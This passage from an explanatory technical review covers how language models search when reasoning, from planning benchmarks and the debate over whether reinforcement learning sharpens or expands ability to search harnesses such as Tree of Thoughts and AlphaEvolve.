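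DeepSeek also tried to build the search in, using Monte Carlo tree search as in AlphaGo. The model divided its answers into steps, a value model judged which steps to pursue, and the researchers then trained both models on the results. According to DeepSeek-AI, this failed for two reasons. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and when the researchers limited the number of continuations at each step, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. Training a value model to judge individual steps reliably was also hard, and a poor one misdirects the whole search. They concluded that tree search could help a finished model answer questions with a good value model, but that they could not use it to improve a model repeatedly, as AlphaGo Zero had.

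### How thorough is the written search?

A reasoning model that backtracks may still search badly. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that such models wander through the possibilities instead of covering them systematically. They asked models to solve problems such as the 24 game and to write each attempt in a fixed format, so that a program could check every step.

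One model, given 12, 13, 2 and 8, tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 and later tried the same sum again as if it were new. It eventually found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. On the same numbers, another model repeated two failed ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. In other problems, models skipped some possibilities, returned to the wrong earlier state, or gave a final answer that contradicted their working.

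Lu and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why skipped branches matter. Suppose a search involves d successive choices between two branches, and q is the chance that the model doesn't skip the branch it needs at a given choice. If m different endpoints are correct, the chance of finding at least one of them is

`P(success) = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m`

A model that skips a needed branch 5% of the time, so that q is 0.95, would have these chances:

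| Choices in a row | One correct endpoint | Ten correct endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

With ten correct endpoints, the model looks almost perfect on problems with up to 20 choices, but its success rate then drops quickly as problems get longer, even though its error rate per choice stays the same. A benchmark of short problems with many correct endpoints would not reveal this weakness.

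The formula assumes that the model misses each solution independently, but solutions in a real search tree often share branches. It also assumes that every skipped branch is an accident. Chess masters skip most branches on purpose, and a model with good intuition about where to look may do the same. Systematic coverage matters most when there is only one solution and no clue where it is, or when the solver must show that no solution exists. The repeated attempts are harder to justify, because a model that tries the same sum twice has failed to use what it already wrote.

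### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, found the sudden failure that this formula describes. It tested models from early 2025 on four puzzles whose size could be increased gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

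The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better. The reasoning models led on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size all of them scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were far below their length limit. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle.

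Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. His comment, which Claude Opus mostly wrote, points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple's first version included such cases, so a model scored zero even if it recognised that the puzzle was impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises the same problem. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They replied that most of the models' failures had begun at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves, so the impossible cases don't explain those failures.

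Lawsen's second objection concerned the length of the answers. If each move takes about ten tokens, a full list of Hanoi moves needs roughly

`tokens ≈ 10 · (2^N − 1)`

That is about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, while the models could write at most 64,000. Apple has removed the cases with more than 12 disks. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and eight require only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models stop early because the list is too long, and he quotes output from one that gives this reason. That doesn't explain Apple's finding that the first wrong move with eight disks came at around move 40 of 255, because stopping early would leave the list unfinished but wouldn't put a wrong move in it.

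In a small trial, Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and nearly all the programs were correct. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning.

Neither Hanoi result is strong evidence about search, because a simple rule determines each move and leaves nothing to explore. The models Apple tested failed to carry out a long procedure without a mistake, which also explains why giving them the procedure didn't help. River Crossing tests search better, since the solver has to choose who crosses and some choices lead to dead ends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong there after about four moves, though it could make around 100 correct moves in Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If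 so, the model was relying heavily on solutions it had learned and could do little searching when it had none.

The technology news site The Decoder reports that Lawsen later said he had meant his comment as a joke and that it was full of errors, but his point about impossible puzzles is correct. The researcher Lawrence Chan, who reproduced some of Apple's results for his critique *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools that products such as ChatGPT give it. That is a fair question about what AI systems can do, which a later section takes up, but it doesn't settle whether the model itself can search.

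### Language models against classical planners

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University had been making a similar case with planning problems since 2022. A planning problem gives a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and a program can check any plan exactly. The group's benchmark, PlanBench, includes problems about rearranging up to five blocks. Early language models did poorly on them. When the group replaced words such as "stack" with meaningless ones, the models failed almost completely, though the logic was unchanged. This suggested that they relied on familiar wording rather than working out the consequences of actions. The same group later found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better.

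The best reply comes from a test on much harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The block problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools. For comparison, three classical planners, which are programs that search for plans systematically, each had 30 minutes per task. The table compares the strongest planner with the strongest language model and includes results from the paper's 2026 revision.

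| Domain | Scorpion Maidu (planner) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, so the claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds. The argument from scrambled names is also much weaker now, at least for the best model. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, GPT-5 still fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite the scrambling, for example by noticing that a puzzle about pushing things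 around a grid must be Sokoban. It never recognised the other four, yet it lost only seven tasks across them.

However, a model can produce a correct plan without searching. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning on the block problems and found that it often moved every block to the table, then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This always works and never needs backtracking. The language models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of actions, such as Childsnack and Spanner. In Sokoban, where a solver usually has to look ahead to avoid fatal pushes, Gemini solved 15 tasks, fewer than any of the three planners. Floortile is an exception, because robots painting a floor can trap themselves there, yet Gemini narrowly beat the planners. Still, much of Gemini's success probably comes from having a good procedure and carrying it out accurately.

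Accuracy over long plans is much better than it was for the models that Apple tested. Several of the correct plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729. But a language model may still return an invalid plan or miss one that exists, so someone has to check its answers. Classical planners keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan. They also need only one processor core and often finish within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

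### Keeping only the text that matters

Some of these failures may occur because a chain of thought keeps everything the model has written in its context, including the dead ends. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) keeps the model's notes in separate blocks and shows it only one block at a time. The model reads an instruction, writes new instructions and any actions to take, and indicates which block to read next. An ordinary program runs this loop.

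In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the instruction "move three disks from A to C" becomes three smaller ones: move two disks from A to B, move the largest disk from A to C, and move two disks from B to C. The model can expand each of these without the others in its context.

Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small transformers from scratch on such steps. The models succeeded more than 99% of the time on new problems with up to 40 blocks, and on a puzzle about sorting a pile of pancakes by flipping its upper part. They did worse at first on Hanoi with up to 15 disks, succeeding 92% of the time when the researchers held back 5% of the steps from training, and 41% when the researchers held back half. Most of the errors came from the arithmetic needed to number the blocks. The researchers then replaced the numbering with a stack, a list in which the program always reads the latest entry first. With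 15% of the steps held back, the new model solved every puzzle up to 20 disks, the largest of which takes more than a million moves.

They used the same arrangement for depth-first search in mazes with exactly one path between any two points. The model received one position and wrote the positions next to it, and the program put these on the stack. The model succeeded in 449 of 450 searches in mazes it had not seen. Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model about 778 times larger, failed every time, usually at the first step. The comparison favors the small model because it had trained on exactly this task and format and Qwen had not.

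The stack also handles backtracking, an important part of the search. When the model reaches a dead end, it adds nothing to the stack, and the program automatically takes the next unexplored position from it. The model never has to remember where to return or what it has already tried, which wandering models get wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can reliably carry out the individual steps of a search if something else keeps the records, but not that a model would organise its own chain of thought this way.

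Futuhi and Sturtevant also prove that, under their assumptions, a model's error rate at each step rises as irrelevant text accumulates, until the model does no better than picking a token at random. This result is about text of unlimited length, however, and GPT-5's plan of 1,729 steps suggests that a large model can write for a long time before the problem becomes serious.

### Is the written trace the real search?

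For some problems, writing out the reasoning must help the model find the answer. The star-graph models of Xu and colleagues got much further when they wrote the steps down, and in Countdown, writing out the search roughly doubled the share of problems solved. Text that only described an answer the model had already found could not have produced such large gains.

On easier problems, a model may write out its reasoning after it has already found the answer. Shojaee and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out each complete solution it considered, and checked where the correct ones appeared. On simple puzzles, it often wrote the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, which cannot have helped it find the answer. On medium-sized puzzles, the wrong solutions mostly came first and the correct one later, as one would expect from a search. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled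 on an early wrong solution and never reached a correct one.

The same study also compared one long chain of thought with many short attempts using the same total number of tokens. It measured performance by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the models without long reasoning did about as well as the reasoning models, so the long text need not have contained anything better than repeated guessing. The reasoning models did better on harder competition problems and on the medium-sized puzzles, even though pass@k favours many short attempts.

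Even when a model needs to write out its steps, they may not show how it reached its answer. In the study by Lu and colleagues, some final answers contradicted the written steps, so they must have come at least partly from something else. Models biased towards a wrong answer can also write a plausible argument for it, as the previous section described. Reading a trace cannot rule this out, but changing it might. In the trace for 4, 6, 9 and 9, a researcher could edit line 5 to list 4 × 6 as already tried, then let the model continue. If the model still wrote 4 × 6 next, it would not be using its record of failed attempts to decide what to try.

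## Does reinforcement learning teach models to search, or sharpen what they knew?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to check its steps and try alternatives during reinforcement learning, without first being fine-tuned on examples of this. It may have learned something new, or it may only have begun to do more often what it had already picked up from ordinary text. Researchers test this by comparing a trained model with its base model, the same network before reinforcement learning. If the trained model solves problems that the base model fails in hundreds of attempts, training has expanded what the model can solve. If the base model eventually solves them too, training has mainly made correct answers more frequent, which researchers call sharpening.

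The training method itself gives a reason to expect sharpening. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each final answer and typically gives 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and many of the experiments below, compares a group of attempts at the same problem. An attempt with reward r(i) gets the score

`A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)`

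where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If one of 16 attempts is correct, it scores 3.87 and each failure scores −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of such groups contain a correct answer, so it learns mostly from problems that it already solves fairly often.

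### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers measure a model's reach with pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

`pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

Suppose model A has a 5% chance on every problem, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
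|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 17 | 58.2% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 60% |

Most users would prefer B, but A can solve some problems that B can't. If reinforcement learning turned A into B, it would have made the model much more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

Nobody knows p for a real model, so researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

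`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. For example, if 4 out of 100 attempts are correct, pass@10 is 35%. The researchers average pass@k over all the problems.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The mathematics tests used Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and allowed 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter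 base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

The gap can widen as training continues. The table shows the results of training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 similar ones and on the easier MATH-500.

| Training steps | Similar problems, pass@1 | Similar problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
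|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The losses at 256 attempts are much smaller than the gains at one attempt, and on MATH-500 the trained model was still slightly ahead after 150 steps. On the 2024 AIME competition, however, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

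Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models. As further evidence, they report that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's texts, though they tested this on only two problems. They also examined a distilled model, which had learned from texts written by DeepSeek-R1. This model solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given, so the size of the network had not limited reinforcement learning.

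AlphaGo Zero had no such limit, even though it started from random play. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has so many possible continuations to choose from that it can find correct answers only because its base model already writes sensible text. Relying on the base model also keeps its attempts close to what the base model would write.

### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens, a change in how a program picks the base model's tokens might achieve the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability p of each complete text to a power:

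`new probability of a text ∝ p(text)^α, with α = 4`

This favours texts that the model considers likely as a whole. Suppose a model opens a solution with step A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. It opens with step B the other 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two endings, so each of those texts has a probability of 30%. Low-temperature sampling, the usual way to sharpen, raises the probabilities of single tokens to a power and would choose A only 16% of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole texts to the same power would choose A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely text.

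No program can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program has the model write 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, favoring the one to which the model assigns a higher probability. After ten rounds, it adds the next 192 tokens.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
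|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the reinforcement-learning model had not been trained on. Lowering the temperature alone achieved two thirds of the gain on MATH-500. Power sampling used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, although *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster at similar accuracy.

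Power sampling is a simple search by the definition used here. It generates alternatives, scores them by the model's own probabilities, and returns to earlier points. The result shows that a base model with a search program can match a model trained with reinforcement learning that has no search program, much as search made AlphaGo Zero stronger than its raw network alone.

Power sampling did not work on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on 120 AIME problems, where reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, power sampling was no better than always taking the most probable token.

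They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model always began with "Alright", and making only that substitution in the base model's answers recovered 35% of the gain.

The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In one counting problem, the trained model added 404 and 405, wrote "Wait" and checked whether it had counted anything twice. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model something about when to check, and made it check more often. But in a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, so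 pauses for checking account for only part of the difference.

At 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model 61.6%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. A mixture of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices can thus be useful even on problems it rarely solves alone. Its own answers were less varied than the mixture's, which may explain the difference, but Zhang and colleagues did not establish this.

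### Problems that start at zero

The best evidence that training can extend what a model can do comes from tasks that the base model never solves. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models for unusually long. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this extended what the models could do on puzzles that the base model did poorly on, such as those involving pictures made of letters. But ProRL's training data were large and mixed, so it is hard to tell what produced the gain.

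Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen the language before. In one family of puzzles, the model has to write a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. That is 12,800 failures, so its average chance of success was probably below one in 4,000.

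Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of the programs fully correct. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. Accuracy barely changed for another 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

This is hard to describe as sharpening, though it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, whose training gave no credit for partial success. With partial credit, a model can learn which failures are closer to a solution, and a search needs the same information to decide where to continue. However, the skills transferred unevenly. On programs that simulate bouncing balls, models trained this way coped with harder versions and some new combinations. They did poorly when a problem required a different kind of solution,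 such as recognising that a special starting position makes the ball's path repeat exactly.

### Combining known skills

A model could also solve new kinds of problems by combining skills it already has. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately. The models often scored above 69% on the individual skills but nearly always failed on problems that needed both. Their accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero.

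Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported in the same year that reinforcement learning does teach models to combine skills they already have. *Select and Improve* (2026) got a different result with chained algebra problems, where each part uses the answer to the previous one. Reinforcement learning considerably improved the model on chains of three to five parts if it had first learned from worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model did not improve at all, even though it could solve each part separately.

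*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar pattern with chains of four operations on text, such as shifting letters or changing their case. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Training on examples of combined operations raised it to 40% when the chains drew on all 21 operations, and reinforcement learning then raised it further, to about 50%.

By contrast, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that reinforcement learning alone enabled models to solve Countdown puzzles with more numbers and with forms of expression they had not practised. Some forms remained harder. For example, both (9 − 9) + (4 × 6) and 9 − (9 − (4 × 6)) make 24 from 4, 6, 9 and 9. Models learned early to write expressions like the first, which splits the work into two equal parts. They stayed unreliable on expressions like the second, which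 nests each step inside the right-hand side of the one before.

The disagreement probably arises because reinforcement learning can lengthen or rearrange combinations of skills once the model produces some by itself. A model that never combines two skills in its attempts earns no reward for doing so. In Countdown, the model may produce such combinations from the start, because ordinary text contains many arithmetic expressions with several operations.

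### Gains that the total hides

Several studies from 2026 suggest that both sides are partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training instead of comparing the total number solved. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving others that it had occasionally solved before, so the total can fall even while the model gains new abilities. Restricting learning to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

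*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) traces the losses to how little the network changes. The model's internal representations stay almost the same during reinforcement learning, so it mostly improves on easy problems by using features it already has. Learning hard problems can expand what the model can solve, but makes it forget how to solve some easy ones. It forgets less on subjects outside the training data, where pass@k can rise.

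*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions the distinction between learning new skills and sharpening old ones. Because errors compound over a long solution, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 50 steps about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail even with 256 attempts. At 95% reliability per step, it succeeds in about 8% of attempts. Training that made existing steps more reliable in this way would add no new kind of step, yet the model could solve problems that were previously out of reach in practice.

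This also makes it harder to accept the conclusion of *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) that the model already had the knowledge before training. In the experiment, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take the second result as proof of their conclusion. The base model could already solve most of the problems, but the increase is what one would expect if training had enabled it to solve a few more. Their better evidence comes from probes that used the model's activations to detect planted reasoning mistakes. The probes did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, so the model had apparently not become better at representing mistakes.

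### The habits that training builds on

Whether reinforcement learning produces a good searcher depends heavily on the base model. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two models with 3 billion parameters the same training on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen 2.5 reached about 60% and Llama 3.2 reached only 30%.

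The researchers looked for four habits in what the models wrote before and during training:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that fails
- subgoal setting, or dividing the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working from the target towards the starting numbers

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether this explained the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display these habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. Llama improved just as much when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the right habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from writing more.

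Examples from outside Countdown also worked. Gandhi and colleagues selected ordinary mathematical web pages that contained such habits and had another model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers. After training on 8.3 million tokens of this text, Llama again improved about as much as Qwen. Training on a similar collection with few of these habits had little effect.

When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking, which worked best in Countdown, and weakened the other two. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as that a product was too high, and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was still generating and testing candidates, but without the phrases that make a text look like a search.

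These experiments used small models and one puzzle. They suggest that reinforcement learning selects and strengthens search habits a model has learned from human text, but has trouble producing them when they are absent. OpenAI and Anthropic train their leading models on a much larger scale and do not release the base versions, so outsiders cannot check whether the same is true of those models.

### What a rare success is worth

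A high pass@k may overstate what a base model can do, because some of its correct answers are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model's guesses aren't random in this way, but they can still be right by luck.

To check whether the base model's rare successes were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. Of the 25 grade-school problems in GSM8K that the model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the same was true of five out of six. Base models also caught up in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

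The same number of attempts can also use different numbers of tokens. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model's answers were twice as long as the base model's, so 64 attempts from the trained model used roughly as many tokens as 128 from the base model. With those attempts, the trained model solved 51.9% of the problems and the base model solved 52.5%. Measured by tokens, the base model caught up sooner than the usual comparison suggests.

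Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. If a model is right once in a thousand attempts, a proof checker can find that success after about a thousand attempts on average. A vote among the answers would usually fail, because a wrong answer is likely to be more common. An imperfect verifier can also fail, as the table shows for one that accepts every correct answer and a small share of the wrong ones.

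| Chance that an attempt is correct | Accepted answers that are correct, if the verifier passes 1% of wrong ones | The same, if it passes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 20% | 96% | 99.96% |

If the verifier is an ordinary test suite or another model, sharpening may therefore be more useful than the ability to solve a wider range of problems over many attempts. Rare successes become valuable once a reliable verifier is available. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the problems a model solves only occasionally are the ones where extra attempts help, so training that leaves the model unable to solve them makes it less useful inside a search, even if its first answers improve. The paper's evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

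## What does a harness add to the model?

A harness can run a model thousands of times on one problem and keep the best result, so even a rare success is useful if the harness can recognise it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harness also builds the prompts and tracks the state of the task, without a person guiding each step.

### The propose-and-check loop

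Most harnesses that search for solutions repeat the same few steps:

1. The model proposes one or more candidates, such as a next step, a program or a proof.
2. A verifier checks each candidate and returns a score or an error message.
3. The harness stores the candidates with their results.
4. The harness selects some of the stored candidates to build on.
5. The model proposes again, with the selected candidates in its prompt, and the loop returns to step 2 until a candidate is good enough or the budget runs out.

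The check tests the model's work from outside the model. A model may write in its chain of thought that 12 + 13 − 2 = 24 and continue from there, whereas a calculator would reject the sum. The store keeps candidates that no longer fit into the model's context, so the harness can return to one from thousands of attempts ago. Because every call starts from a fresh prompt, the harness can develop many branches in parallel without a bad idea in one distracting the model in another. The loop can also continue long past the length limit of a single chain of thought. A thousand answers of 64,000 tokens each add up to 64 million tokens.

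A harness that only proposes candidates, checks them, and returns the best one is doing rejection sampling, also called repeated sampling. Any claim that search adds value needs evidence that search beats this baseline with the same model and verifier.

### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) built such a loop around GPT-4, then the strongest language model, and tested it on 100 fairly hard games of 24. The idea came from Newell and Simon's account of problem solving as search through a tree.

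A solution consists of three equations. For example, the first equation for 4, 9, 10 and 13 might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. At each step, GPT-4 proposes several possible equations. The harness then prompts GPT-4 to rate each candidate "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", based on whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. It collects three ratings for each candidate, keeps the five candidates with the best ratings, and moves on to the next equation.

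| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first equation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. GPT-4 usually wrote the rest of the equations anyway. The harness let it reject a bad first step before building on it. Even when the harness kept only one candidate per step, so GPT-4 could not backtrack, the success rate rose from 4% to 45%. Much of the gain therefore came from comparing steps before choosing one.

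The often-quoted rise from 4% to 74% in the game of 24 exaggerates what the search added. The fairer baseline is the best of 100 chains, at 49%, because a few lines of code can check an answer. If each chain had had the same 4% chance on every game, 100 of them would have solved 98% of the games. GPT-4 must therefore have had almost no chance on about half of them, and the tree search solved many of these. But the search took a lot of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 70 positions per game with four model calls each, or some 280 calls.

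Models trained with reinforcement learning now solve many of the similar Countdown puzzles, and much harder planning tasks, without an outside program, as earlier sections described. Although these tests differ from the 100 games, the results suggest that a language model doesn't need a harness for puzzles of this size. A harness could still keep a list of failed attempts to help the model avoid the repeated sums that Lu and colleagues found.

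### Evolving programs

A search tree only three equations deep is very shallow. For open research problems, DeepMind has instead used loops that imitate natural selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the basic design, in which the harness keeps a population of programs, a language model "mutates" some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results.

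The first of these systems was FunSearch, in 2023. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as the first time language models had written functions that helped discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. In the card game Set, each card has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. One of FunSearch's problems was to find the largest collection of such cards, with any number of features, that contains no set. FunSearch evolved a short function that gave each card a priority, and a fixed program then added cards in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a set. For cards with eight features, this produced a larger collection than anyone had found.

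Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe its successor in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change, and a function that scores each new version. In each round, the harness builds a prompt from the current program, several earlier programs, their scores and any background material from the user. The model returns edits to the code. The harness applies them, runs the new program and stores it with its score. It can run easy tests first and save those that need more computation for programs that pass.

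If the harness always built on the best program, the population would soon consist of its close relatives. AlphaEvolve's selection therefore combines two older ideas. Island models let several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members, and the MAP-elites algorithm keeps the best program of each kind, even if other kinds score higher. Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, but *CreativeBench* (2026) lists typical settings for OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation. OpenEvolve keeps 1,000 programs on five islands, and a tenth of them migrate between islands every 50 generations. It uses 70% of its selections to build on what works and 20% to explore, and it filters out near-duplicates.

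AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4 × 4 matrix consists of four 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49. Earlier methods also took fewer than 49, but they don't work on blocks, so they can't speed up the multiplication of larger matrices in the same way.

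AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by improving a standard optimisation program that searches for multiplication methods. Over 15 mutations, it made changes that included random noise, to help the program explore, and a penalty that pushed the program's numbers towards whole or half values. The score measured the fewest multiplications a program reached and how often it reached that number from random starting points. The second measure could improve while the first stayed the same, so it gave the kind of partial credit that helped Sun and colleagues' models learn Manufactoria.

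Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

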